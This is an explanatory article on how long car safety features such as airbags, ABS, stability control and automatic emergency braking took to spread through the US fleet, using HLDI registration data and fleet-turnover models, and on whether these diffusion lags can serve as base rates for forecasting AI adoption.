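# Safety technology diffusion lags as base rates for forecasting AI adoption

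## What a diffusion lag is and how it serves as a base rate

Driver airbags have been on continuous sale in the United States since the 1984 model year, but in 2010, 26 years later, about 13% of registered vehicles still had none. Both figures come from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012). The institute (HLDI), a research body funded by American insurers, matches the equipment on each car model with national registration counts. In 2012 it predicted that airbags would reach 95% of registered vehicles in 2016.

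The diffusion lag of a technology is the time between its first sale and a stated level of spread, such as 50% or 95%. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) estimates that a safety technology takes three decades or longer to reach 95% of vehicles (Cars.com, *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market*, 2012). If HLDI's prediction for the driver airbag was right, its lag to 95% was a fairly typical 32 years. The last 5% can take decades more because some owners keep their old cars.

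Few technologies have as full a record as car safety. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have only a few years of data, so the lags of older technologies are an obvious place to start. How much car safety can help them depends on why its lags were so long.

Six features come up again and again in the record:

- Seat belts hold people in their seats during a crash.
- Frontal airbags inflate from the steering wheel and dashboard within about 50 milliseconds of a severe frontal impact, just before the occupant would hit those surfaces.
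- Antilock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels locking under hard braking, so that the driver can still steer.
- Electronic stability control (ESC), an extension of ABS, brakes single wheels to stop a skid.
- Rear cameras show the driver the area behind the vehicle.
- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent.

### From the first model to actual use

A safety feature usually starts as an expensive option on a few luxury models. Over the following years, carmakers extend it to mainstream models and make it standard equipment. It then reaches the rest of the fleet only as new cars replace old ones, a process called fleet turnover. Some features have one more stage, because the driver has to buckle them, switch them on or leave them on.

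Three measures track different stages of a vehicle safety feature's spread. The new-sales share is the percentage of new vehicles sold in a year that have the feature. The fleet share is the percentage of all registered vehicles that have it. The use share is the percentage of people who use the feature when it is installed, or of trips on which it is used.

The airbag shows how far apart the figures for new cars and for cars on the road can be. Charles Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) compiles yearly figures for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The figures below cover passenger cars with any frontal airbag, by model year for new cars and by calendar year for cars on the road.

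| Year | New cars with a frontal airbag | Cars on the road with a frontal airbag |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1990 | 26% | 2% |
| 1992 | 51% | 7% |
| 1995 | 99.5% | 23% |
| 2000 | 100% | 55% |
| 2005 | 100% | 81% |
| 2010 | 100% | 93% |
| 2012 | 100% | 95% |

Counting from 1984, airbags took eight years to reach half of new cars and 16 to reach half of the cars on the road. They took 11 years to pass 95% of new cars and 28 to reach 95% of cars on the road. In 1995, more than three in four cars on the road still had no airbag, so that year's sales figures alone would have made airbags look far more common than they were.

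The 28-year lag here and HLDI's 32-year lag are both defensible because they cover different vehicles. Kahane's table covers only passenger cars, while HLDI also counted pickups, vans and SUVs, which got airbags later. In 1992, only 13% of new light trucks and vans had an airbag, compared with 51% of new cars. The start date is also debatable. The public bought 10,281 large General Motors cars with optional airbags in the 1974 and 1975 model years, but no carmaker offered airbags again until the mid-1980s. Counting from 1974 makes the lag for cars 38 years. A quoted lag is therefore hard to interpret without its start date, its threshold and the set of vehicles it covers.

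For airbags, the use share adds almost nothing because the bag deploys without any action by the occupant, though some pickups have an off switch for the passenger bag. By contrast, about 99% of cars on American roads had front seat belts of some kind by 1983, based on Kahane's tables, but only 14% of people wore them in 1983 and 1984. Use reached 86% in 2012. A forecast of lives saved based on the fleet share of belts would have been wrong for decades.

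Another measure in the literature is the percentage of model series that offer a feature, with each series counted once however many cars it sells. In the 1990 model year, a quarter of series offered a driver airbag, while only 3% of registered vehicles had one available. HLDI warns that this measure can mislead because new features appear first on luxury cars, which sell in small numbers.

The other is availability. HLDI counts a feature as available on a car if it was standard or optional on that model, and counts the car as equipped only if it has the feature. In the 2024 edition of *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles*, HLDI found that front AEB was available on 36% of registered vehicles in 2023 and estimated that 28% were equipped with it. HLDI's 2012 figures count only availability, so they somewhat overstate how many cars had a feature that was a common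 option.

### The S-curve

The airbag columns in the table follow an S-curve, as adoption of many technologies does. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again. At first, few models have the feature and it is expensive. Later, most new cars have it, so nearly every scrapped car is replaced by one with the feature. At the end, only the oldest cars lack it, and they leave the road slowly. The share of cars on the road with airbags rose by seven percentage points between 1995 and 1996, but by less than one point a year between 2010 and 2012.

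Forecasters fit formulas to this shape. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of forecasting methods by a US expert committee, describes two common ones, the Fisher-Pry and Gompertz curves. In the Fisher-Pry curve, the share that has the technology divided by the share that lacks it grows by a constant factor each year. If *f* is the share that has it at time *t*, then ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *a* + *bt*, so plotting the left side against time gives a straight line. The Gompertz curve is asymmetric. It grows fastest at about 37% of its final level, then levels off more gradually.

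The spread of airbags through cars on the road followed the Fisher-Pry rule fairly well from 1995. The ratio of cars with airbags to cars without was 0.31 that year, 1.2 in 2000, 4.4 in 2005 and 14 in 2010, so it grew by factors of about 4.0, 3.6 and 3.3 over the three five-year periods. Between 1990 and 1995, it had grown thirteenfold. A forecaster who extended that early growth from 1995 would have expected 80% of cars to have airbags by 2000, but only 55% did. The early growth came from carmakers adding airbags to new cars, and they had finished doing so by 1995. After that, the share of cars with airbags could grow only as fast as people replaced their cars.

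### Base rates, reference classes and the outside view

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. A forecaster who starts from the base rate and then adjusts for what is special about the case at hand is taking the outside view. In the inside view, the forecaster instead uses the details of the case itself, such as its plans and obstacles, to predict how events will unfold.

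Suppose a forecaster in 2012 wanted to know when 95% of vehicles would have front AEB, which carmakers had introduced in the 2006 model year. On the inside view, they would look at the price of radar sensors, carmakers' plans and the mood at NHTSA. On the outside view, they would start with HLDI's prediction that year that driver airbags would have a lag of 32 years. They would add 32 years to 2006 to get 2038, and only then ask whether AEB was likely to spread faster or slower. HLDI's 2024 projection, based on 17 years of registrations, is 2045. If that projection holds, the airbag-based estimate would have been about seven years too early, but much closer than a guess that AEB would take ten or fifteen years.

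The weak point is the choice of cases. The National Research Council describes a procedure by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong that is meant to make this choice more systematic. An administrator defines the target situation with advice from unbiased experts, or from experts with opposing biases. At least five experts then list as many past analogies as they can, without yet considering how close each one is. They rate each analogy for similarity and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the target. Finally, the administrator turns the ratings into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the highest-rated analogy. The rule makes it harder to pick the analogy that gives the answer one wanted, but it does not help if the experts all remember the same famous successes.

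A reference class made up only of car safety features that reached nearly every car leaves out the ones that stalled, so it makes diffusion look faster and more certain than it is. Curve-adaptive headlights, which swivel as the car turns, went on sale in the 2004 model year, and by 2023 they were on about 7% of registered vehicles. The causes of past adoption may also no longer operate, and the National Research Council cautions that extrapolating from historical data becomes harder when the forces behind the trend change substantially.

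### Why AI forecasts need an adoption lag

Many forecasts about AI concern what a system will be able to do and by what date. Capability alone is a poor guide to effects on the world, which also depend on how many people use the technology. For example, Kahane reports that four NHTSA analyses between 1992 and 2001 each estimated that airbags cut a car driver's risk of death by 11% or 12%. The benefit to a driver with an airbag barely changed, but the number of lives saved also depended on how many drivers had one, which rose enormously.

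The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish four things that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. They argue that a technology has its impact as it diffuses, and that for AI this will take decades.

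The airbag went through all four stages. The invention was the "safety cushion" for cars that the engineering technician John Hetrick patented in 1953. According to History.com's *Federal legislation makes airbags mandatory*, he sent sketches to Ford, General Motors and Chrysler the next year and got no reply. Innovation came about two decades later, with the General Motors cars of the 1970s. Adoption was a buyer paying for the option, and diffusion was the long rise shown in the table above. A diffusion lag is measured from first sale, so it leaves out those two decades. Anyone who wants to apply car lags to AI has to decide whether the equivalent of a first sale is a published method, a public chatbot, or a product built for a particular job.

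Software can also become available without anyone having to replace a physical product. A company can offer a new AI product to everyone online on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption means use, and that people need time to change their habits and workflows and to learn where a product fails. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If they are right, a closer parallel for AI may be seat belts in 1983, which were in nearly every car but mostly unworn.

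Their argument fits best where effects depend on many users, as with productivity across an economy. It fits less well where a few users could do a great deal of good or harm. In those cases, the lag to 50% or 95% adoption is probably the wrong quantity to forecast.

### Regulation, price and turnover

Three things could explain why car safety lags are as long as they are, and why some are shorter than others.

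Regulation is the most visible influence on the pace of diffusion. A mandate requires the feature on every new vehicle, often after a phase-in over several years. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by manufacturers to do the same without a law. *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), published by HLDI's parent body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), credits mandates, pledges and the IIHS's own safety ratings with a strong influence on the pace. The airbag is less clear evidence of regulation's influence, because NHTSA's 1984 rule required automatic protection, which carmakers could also provide with self-fastening seat belts, and most did so at first. By the 1997 model year every new car had two frontal airbags, a year before the law required them.

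Price affects how quickly safety features spread because they begin as costly options. Cheaper parts would let carmakers put a feature on ordinary models. But a mandate also raises production volume, which may lower the price, so the effects of price and mandates are hard to separate.

However quickly carmakers adopt a safety feature, it can't reach 95% of the fleet until enough older cars leave the road. Airbags took 28 years to reach that share, and 17 of those years came after practically every new car had one. Americans are also keeping their vehicles longer. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, puts the average age of a passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, about 10% higher than a decade earlier.

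An average lag also doesn't show how waiting times differ between people. If safety features start on luxury cars and reach everyone else through the used-car market, buyers of expensive new cars get the protection first and people who drive old cars get it last. The lag for the whole fleet doesn't measure how large that gap has been, or whether the people who waited longest were also the most likely to crash.

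## Registration records: how long each safety feature took to spread

Most published lags for American car safety features come from a single series of bulletins. HLDI issued an edition in 2012 and has updated it nearly every year since, adding some features and dropping others. The bulletins are good evidence because HLDI counts registered vehicles instead of asking people what they own, but the counts depend on several steps of estimation. The last step is the least certain, and it produces the best-known figures, the years in which a feature reaches 95% of vehicles.

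### How the series works

HLDI lists the vehicle series on sale in each model year and records whether a feature was standard, optional or not available on each. A series is roughly what a buyer would call a model, such as the Honda Accord. HLDI then joins the list to registration counts, which start in 1976 and come from the data company S&P Global. If a feature was standard on a series in 2020, every 2020 vehicle of that series still registered counts as having it. HLDI adds up these vehicles to work out what share of the fleet has the feature.

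For 2023, HLDI counted only the 40 most recent model years. Older cars have almost none of the features, so leaving them out should make the published shares very slightly too high. S&P Global has also revised its counts, and HLDI uses the original numbers up to 2008 and the revised ones from 2009.

Optional features are harder to count. If AEB was a $1,000 extra, registration counts don't show which buyers paid for it, so most of the older bulletins reported only availability. For the newer ones, 13 manufacturers gave HLDI data tied to vehicle identification numbers, which show what the factory installed on each car. HLDI calculates how often buyers chose each option, given the model year, size, class and base price, and applies those rates to similar cars from other makers. Where it lacks that detail, it uses regression models, which in the worst case include only model year and price.

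HLDI tested how much its estimates depend on which manufacturers supplied data by leaving out one manufacturer at a time. Most estimates of the share of vehicles equipped with a feature barely changed, but leaving out any of a few manufacturers had a larger effect. HLDI had no take-up data for ESC, so its ESC figures count only availability.

### The lags, feature by feature

The table's figures for ABS and driver airbags come from the 2012 edition, because the 2024 edition no longer covers them. All other figures come from the 2024 edition. Front crash prevention is HLDI's term for systems that warn of a collision ahead, brake, or do both. Blind spot monitoring alerts the driver to a vehicle alongside, and lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts over a lane marking.

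| Feature | First model year | Mandate, pledge or market | Latest observed fleet share | Projected year of 95% | Lag to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 1985 | Market | 88% available (2010) | 2015 (available) | 30 years |
| Driver airbag | 1984 | Mandate, phased in | 88% available (2010) | 2016 (available) | 32 years |
| ESC | 1995 | Mandate from September 2011 | 80% available (2023) | 2034 (available) | 39 years |
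| Front crash prevention | 2000 | Pledge, through AEB | 44% available, 32% equipped (2023) | 2044 (equipped) | 44 years |
| Rear camera | 2002 | Mandate from May 2018 | 66% available, 57% equipped (2023) | 2040 (equipped) | 38 years |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | Market | 13% available, 7% equipped (2023) | After 2050 (equipped) | Over 46 years |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | Market | 41% available, 28% equipped (2023) | 2045 (equipped) | 40 years |
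| Front AEB | 2006 | Pledge; mandate not yet in force | 36% available, 28% equipped (2023) | 2045 (equipped) | 39 years |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | Market | 44% available, 30% equipped (2023) | 2045 (equipped) | 38 years |

All the lags in the last column are forecasts. Two of the forecast dates, for ABS and airbags, have passed, but HLDI dropped both features from the series, so the 2024 edition doesn't show whether those forecasts were right. The airbag date was probably about right, because in Kahane's separate count 95% of passenger cars had an airbag by 2012, and pickups and vans were running later. HLDI has also revised its forecasts. In the 2012 edition it expected ESC to reach 95% in 2029, and in the 2024 edition it expected 2034. So "three to four decades" is HLDI's forecast for most of these features, not an observed lag.

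The lags for ABS and airbags are based on vehicles for which the feature was available, while most of the others are based on vehicles equipped with it. HLDI found that a feature reaches half the fleet one to five years later when only equipped vehicles are counted. This change of measure accounts for some of the apparent slowing between the 1980s features and the later ones.

According to *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for the IIHS, ESC became standard on every new model in the 2017 model year, 22 years after it first appeared in cars. The rule requiring it dates from 2011 but did not at first apply to pickups over 10,000 pounds. If HLDI's projection is right, ESC will take another 17 years to spread through the rest of the fleet.

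Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has changed status more than any other feature since the 2024 edition. Twenty carmakers pledged in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last deadline, which covered heavier pickups and vans. A federal rule with tougher performance tests is due to take effect in September 2029, though in November 2026 NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed a delay to 2031.

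The share of registered vehicles with automatic emergency braking has also kept rising. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2020) put it at 8% in 2019, against about 28% in 2023. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a slide presentation on driver assistance by a senior HLDI official, gives 32.4%. According to the National Safety Council's summary, HLDI's 2025 edition predicts 55% by 2029.

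### ABS kept pace with airbags without a mandate

ABS and driver airbags look like a natural experiment on the effect of a mandate. They went on continuous sale a year apart, but NHTSA required only the airbags, in a phase-in that began in September 1996. Early safety research on ABS did not find a benefit. Even so, in 2010 both features were available on 88% of registered vehicles.

ABS was also ahead early on. In 1990, HLDI found it available on 6% of registered vehicles, compared with 3% for airbags. These data don't show that the airbag mandate had no effect.

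The two 88% figures measure slightly different things. Airbags were rarely optional. In the 1990 model year, they were standard on 23% of series and optional on only 2%, while ABS was standard on 17% and optional on 12%. ABS was available on 6% of registered vehicles, but vehicles on which it was optional made up five of those six percentage points. Many of those buyers presumably declined it, so the true share with ABS in 2010 was somewhat below 88%, by an unknown amount.

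Regulation also influenced the last stage of ABS's spread. Carmakers knew that ESC, which builds on ABS hardware, would become compulsory in September 2011, so they had a reason to put ABS on every remaining model. By the 2010 model year, it was standard on 99% of series. The counts can't show how common airbags would have been in 2010 without a rule, because that requires comparing policies.

Slow regulation does not explain every 30-year lag, since ABS took about 30 years with no regulator involved. HLDI also listed no federal requirement for side airbags, which first appeared in the 1995 model year, as ESC did. By 2010 side airbags were available on 49% of registered vehicles and ESC on 27%, although only ESC had an upcoming mandate.

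### Available is not equipped

In HLDI's 2023 count, AEB was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7%, so it was available on 36.3%. HLDI estimates that about 27.5% of vehicles actually had it. About 7 points of that came from vehicles on which AEB was optional, which implies that buyers chose the option about 44% of the time.

Rear cameras were standard on 41.7% of vehicles, optional on 24.6% and present on 57.3%, so the same calculation implies that about 63% of vehicles with an optional camera had one. Adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which maintains both following distance and lane position, was available on 12% of vehicles but present on only 5%. The gap between availability and presence depends on how long a feature stays optional and how many buyers think it is worth paying for, so a forecaster can't apply one correction factor to every technology.

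A second data set, from the carmakers themselves, makes it possible to check the picture for new vehicles without estimating anyone's choices. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) comes from a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. Nine manufacturers, with about 80% of the US market between them, reported what they had installed on some 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The share with AEB rose as follows:

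| Model year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicles with AEB | 4% | 9% | 25% | 39% | 56% | 71% | 80% | 85% | 94% |

In HLDI's count of model series for the 2015 model year, AEB was standard on 6% and optional on 33%. Reading this as 39% of new cars having AEB would have overstated the share by a factor of about ten. The PARTS group leaves out BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla, among others, so the figure for the whole market was probably a bit above 4%, but not by enough to matter. By 2023 the series count understated the share instead. AEB was standard on 78% of series and optional on 10%, while 94% of the vehicles in the PARTS data had it, presumably because the models without it sold in small numbers.

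The ranking of features can also differ between new vehicles and all registered vehicles. In 2015, blind spot warning was the most common of the 14 features that PARTS tracks, at 25% of new vehicles. By 2023 it had reached 73%, but AEB was far more common. Among all registered vehicles that year, HLDI still put blind spot monitoring slightly ahead, at 30% to AEB's 28%, because cars from the years when it led were still on the road. The 2025 edition projects that it will still be ahead in 2029, at 56% to 55%.

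In 2023, automatic emergency braking (AEB) was on nearly every new vehicle but only about a quarter of the fleet, roughly where Kahane's figures put airbags in 1995. Airbags took another 17 years to reach 95% of cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expects AEB to take another 22 years to reach 95% of a fleet that also includes pickups, vans and SUVs.

### The feature that stalled

Curve-adaptive headlights went on sale two years before AEB and initially spread at a similar pace. By the 2015 model year they were standard on 15% of vehicle series. Carmakers then started removing them from standard equipment, and the share fell every year until 2020. It recovered to 15% by 2023, with another 20% of series offering them as an option.

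HLDI suggests that ordinary LED headlights might have slowed the spread of swivelling ones. When its sister organisation, the IIHS, began rating headlights, many LED lamps that don't swivel earned the top rating of "good", including those on the 2022 Honda Insight and the much more expensive Genesis G90. If these lamps light the road well enough, a carmaker has little reason to pay for motors to turn them. HLDI has no direct evidence on why carmakers changed their minds.

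HLDI's text gives figures for seven features exactly nine years after each one's first model year. Comparing the features at the same age can help show whether early numbers could have predicted how long each one took to spread.

| Feature | Ninth year | New series, standard / optional | Available in fleet, ninth year | Available in fleet, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot monitoring | 2016 | 7% / 54% | 14% | 44% |
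| ESC | 2004 | 23% / 14% | 7% | 80% |
| Rear parking sensors | 2004 | 6% / 18% | about 4% | 58% |
| Lane departure warning | 2014 | 2% / 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Front AEB | 2015 | 6% / 33% | about 4% | 36% |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2013 | 13% / 18% | 4% | 13% |
| Front crash prevention | 2009 | 1% / 6% | under 1% | 44% |

Nine years after introduction, the headlights had reached the same share of the fleet as AEB and lane departure warning, and they were standard on more new vehicle series than either. The headlights were available on 13% of vehicles after 19 years, and AEB on 36% after 17. Front crash prevention had by far the slowest start of the seven features but ended up well ahead of the headlights.

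Seven features are a small sample, and some of the later differences come from pledges and mandates that sales data could not have predicted. Still, the table suggests that a short early record is a poor guide to which technologies will spread most, and nine years is considerably more data than exists for AI chatbots. HLDI projects that the headlights will reach 95% some time after 2050 but says they may never reach it.

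### What the counts miss

Registration records cover equipment, not use, so a car whose owner has switched off the lane departure warning counts the same as one whose owner relies on it. The records also weight every vehicle equally, although people typically drive newer cars farther each year, so the share of miles covered by vehicles with a feature is probably higher than the fleet share. HLDI uses data on what the factory offered, so a rear camera added later to an old car doesn't appear.

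A bigger problem for anyone who wants a base rate is survivorship bias in the choice of features. HLDI, an insurance research body, tracks features that look likely to reduce claims, so a feature that failed in its first few years would rarely be included. It included forward collision warning in 2012 because an evaluation of one Mercedes system had shown promising results. It added rear AEB in the 2024 edition because of what it called "profound benefits" for insurance losses, when the feature was already standard on 23% of new series.

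One feature missing from both editions is the self-fastening seat belt, which most carmakers first used to meet NHTSA's 1984 rule. Carmakers abandoned these belts once airbags replaced them, so they never got near 95% and have no lag to that level.

The table shows how long a safety feature takes to spread if it catches on, but it gives almost no information about how often features catch on. A forecaster needs both. If half of all promising features stall, a new one has roughly even odds of reaching 95% in about 38 years or never reaching it. Nobody can work out the real proportion that stall from HLDI's list, where curve-adaptive headlights are the only clear laggard among the nine features in the first table.

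HLDI's lags also exclude false starts. ABS first appeared on the 1971 Chrysler Imperial, but HLDI counts from the 1985 model year, when ABS came onto the market for good. Counting from 1971 would lengthen the lag from 30 years to 44.

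## Projection models: fleet turnover and the forecasts built on it

Nearly every date for a safety feature reaching 95% of cars on American roads is a projection that combines how fast carmakers add the feature to new cars with how fast old cars leave the road. The rate at which old cars leave changes slowly and is fairly easy to model. The Highway Loss Data Institute's worst short-range forecasting error came from the rate at which carmakers add features, but a gradual slowdown in scrappage has probably also pushed its long-range dates back.

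### A toy model of turnover

Suppose carmakers sell the same number of cars every year and every car lasts exactly L years. The fleet then always consists of the last L years of sales, in equal amounts. A new feature goes on sale in year 0, and its new-sales share rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over r years, where r is no greater than L. After t years, the fleet share depends on the stage:

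- Up to year r, it is t²/(2rL). Growth is slow at first because few model years have the feature and only some of the cars in each one do.
- Between year r and year L, it is (t − r/2)/L, a straight line. Every new car has the feature and every scrapped car dates from before year 0, so the share rises by 1/L each year.
- From year L until year L + r, the share of cars still *without* the feature is (r − (t − L))²/(2rL).

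A 95% date depends on the last formula. By then, the only cars without the feature are those sold between year t − L and year r. Among cars sold in year s, the proportion without it is 1 − s/r. Adding up that proportion over those years and dividing by L gives the formula. Growth slows because some of the cars leaving the road already have the feature.

Setting the share without the feature to 5% and solving gives t = L + r − √(0.1rL). (This holds if r is more than a tenth of L. For quicker roll-outs, the fleet passes 95% on the straight line.)

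ESC went on sale in 1995 and was on practically every new vehicle by about 2012, a rollout of roughly 17 years. If cars last 25 years, the toy model estimates that ESC will reach 95% of vehicles on the road about 35.5 years after its introduction, in 2030. The table compares the toy model with HLDI's counts and latest projection.

| Year | Toy model, ESC fleet share | HLDI, ESC available |
|---|---|---|
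| 2010 | 26% | 27% |
| 2014 | 42% | 47% |
| 2019 | 62% | 69% |
| 2023 | 77% | 80% |
| Year of 95% | 2030 | 2034 (projected) |

The toy model does surprisingly well with only two inputs. It runs a little behind the real fleet through 2023, then reaches 95% about four years ahead of HLDI's projection. Both gaps probably arise because real cars aren't all scrapped at 25. Many leave the road much earlier, which removes cars without ESC sooner than the model assumes, and a minority last 30 or 40 years, which slows the final stage of turnover.

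Even if r is 0, so that every new car has the feature from the first day, the formula gives a minimum of 23.75 years for the fleet to reach 95%. HLDI made a similar calculation in 2012, according to *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market*. It divided about 240 million registered vehicles by about 10 million new ones a year and got at least 24 years for the whole fleet. The 10 million undercounts annual sales because it includes only cars registered in the same calendar year as their model year. Model-year 2008 vehicles, for example, numbered 10.8 million in 2008 and 13.6 million by 2010.

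A different calculation with more recent figures gives nearly the same answer. Experian's *Automotive Market Trends Report Q4 2025* lists a starting fleet of 292.3 million vehicles, 16.2 million new registrations during 2025, and 12.0 million vehicles leaving the road. At 12 million a year, replacing the starting fleet would take a little over 24 years. The other 4.2 million new vehicles enlarged the fleet.

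Near the ESC values, each year cut from the roll-out brings the 95% date forward by about 0.8 years, and each extra year of car life pushes it back by nearly 0.9. Cutting the roll-out from 17 years to 12 would therefore bring the date forward by only four years. Most of the 35.5 years comes from how long cars last, which a safety regulator can do little about. This minimum delay doesn't apply to a technology that has no old stock to wear out.

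### Choosing a lifetime

The answer depends heavily on L, the assumed life of a car. The main argument for 25 years is that it makes the average car in the toy fleet 12.5 years old (L/2), close to the real American figure of about 13. Airbag data suggest a somewhat shorter life for an earlier period. Airbags took about 11 years to spread through new passenger cars, so with L = 25 the formula gives 30.8 years to reach 95%, while Kahane's figures show 28. A life of 22 years would match Kahane's figures.

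Assuming that every car lasts equally long affects a forecast as much as the lifespan chosen. The opposite assumption is that the same fraction of cars leaves the road each year, whatever their age. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports a scrappage rate of 4.5% a year. If that rate applied equally to new and old cars, a feature fitted to every new car would need about 65 years to reach 95% of cars on the road. Because the two assumptions give such different forecasts, a serious projection has to use actual scrappage rates by age.

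### How HLDI projects a fleet

HLDI's method does this. Its 2012 edition sets out the procedure in the most detail, and later editions keep the same structure:

1. **Count future new vehicles.** In the 2012 edition, HLDI averaged new registrations over the last five years, got 9.87 million, rounded to 10 million and held that number flat until 2050. Later editions let the number grow at its 30-year average rate.
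2. **Age the existing vehicles.** For each age, HLDI averages the rates at which past registrations fell as vehicles reached it. Model-year 2008 vehicles turned three in 2011, and the average loss at that age was 1.46%, so 13.57 million of them became 13.37 million.
3. **Predict the share with the feature.** HLDI fits a probit regression to past registrations. The outcome is the share of vehicles with the feature in each combination of calendar year and model year, and those two years are the only predictors.
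4. **Put them together.** The predicted share for each model year, weighted by how many of its vehicles are still registered, gives the fleet share. Where the law requires the feature, HLDI can set the share to 100% for every later model year.

The probit in step 3 has the form share = Φ(a + b × calendar year + c × model year). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 100% along an S-curve. HLDI estimates a, b and c by regression on the years it has already observed, then extends the curve.

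The regression has no term for prices, regulation, carmakers' plans or the mix of models that people buy. HLDI considered forecasting by make and series but judged it difficult, if not impossible, because it would have to guess which models will be popular decades from now. The forecast combines detailed data on how cars age with a fitted curve for adoption, which HLDI overrides in some cases to account for a mandate or a pledge.

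### What a mandate could save

HLDI has also used the model to project how quickly a feature would spread if every new car had it. The 2012 edition projected that forward collision warning, then available on about 1% of registered vehicles, would reach 95% in 2049 on its existing trend. If every new vehicle had it from model year 2013, it would reach 95% in 2034, about 15 years sooner.

Three years later, the time a mandate could save was much smaller. In the 2015 edition, HLDI projected that front crash prevention would reach 95% in 2045 without a mandate and in 2039 with a mandate for 2016 models. That six-year difference was the largest for any feature HLDI tested.

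Carmakers were now adding the feature faster on their own (42% of new vehicle series offered it in model year 2014, up from 12% in 2010), so a mandate would add less. The projected date under a mandate had also moved back five years, though the hypothetical mandate started only three years later, because HLDI now assumed that cars would last longer.

The two runs take 21 and 23 years after the imagined rule to reach 95%. The toy model's floor is 23.75 years. HLDI's 2024 projections for real requirements are similar, with ESC reaching 95% in 2034, 23 years after its mandate began, and rear cameras in 2040, 22 years after theirs. Airbags in passenger cars, the only comparable case observed to completion, took less time, 17 years from when practically every new car had them.

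These runs overstate how quickly a mandate could take effect. HLDI published the 2012 edition in April of that year, months before most 2013 models went on sale, and no regulator could have written a rule that fast. The runs also understate the time a mandate could save for a feature that would otherwise stall, because HLDI compared each mandate with a trend that assumes adoption will continue until it is complete. For such a feature, the savings could be much more than six years.

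### The track record

None of HLDI's 95% dates can be checked against its own data yet. It has stopped tracking ABS, driver airbags and side airbags, the last of which it projected in 2012 would reach 95% in 2026. The remaining evidence is a series of revisions to dates still in the future and some five-year forecasts that have come due.

The table shows the year each feature was projected to reach 95% of registered vehicles in seven editions of the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) forecasts. They include *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017) and *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020), which has two rows because HLDI also ran a recession scenario. For ESC, HLDI always counted vehicles on which the feature was available. For the other features, it counted vehicles this way in 2012 and 2015,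 but from 2017 it counted only vehicles equipped with the feature.

| Edition | Assumed yearly growth in new registrations | ESC | Front crash prevention | AEB | Rear cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0% | 2029 | 2049 (warning only) | – | – |
| 2015 | 2.0% | 2032 | 2045 | – | 2036 |
| 2017 | 0.9% | – | 2043 | 2045 | 2039 |
| 2020 | 1.2% | 2033 | 2043 | 2045 | 2038 |
| 2020, recession | Falls, then 1.2% | 2035 | 2044 | 2046 | 2039 |
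| 2022 | 0.5% | 2035 | 2044 | 2045 | 2040 |
| 2023 | 0.2% | 2035 | 2045 | 2045 | 2040 |
| 2024 | 0.7% | 2034 | 2044 | 2045 | 2040 |

Electronic stability control (ESC) is the cleanest test because its definition never changed and the law had settled its share of new sales before the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) made its first forecast. HLDI's forecast date for ESC was 17 years away in 2012 and still 10 years away in 2024, so it had slipped by five years.

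HLDI's forecast for the middle of the curve was much more accurate. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported at the time that ESC had taken 16 years to reach 25% of vehicles and that HLDI expected it to take another four to reach 50%. ESC was in 47% of vehicles in 2014, so it must have passed half at about the expected time, even though a forecast for the last few cars could still be several years off.

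The projected date for front crash prevention moved earlier, from 2049 to 2044. The 2012 projection covered only warning systems and counted cars on which they were available, while the 2024 projection also includes braking systems and counts only cars with a system installed. Counting only installed systems should have pushed the date later, so the underlying improvement was probably more than five years.

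The forecasts for a few years ahead can be checked properly, although the results are themselves HLDI estimates.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AEB on about 5% of vehicles in 2021 | 18% |
| 2017 | Rear cameras on more than half in 2021 | 49% |
| 2019 | AEB on 24% in 2023 | 28% |
| 2019 | Rear cameras on more than half in 2023 | 57% |
| 2019 | Curve-adaptive headlights on 10% in 2023 | 7% |

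The 2019 forecasts come from the IIHS article on that year's study, and the results come from the 2022 and 2024 editions. The results for rear cameras were close to the forecast both times. By 2017 the camera mandate had already been adopted and was a year away, and nearly all new vehicle series offered a camera.

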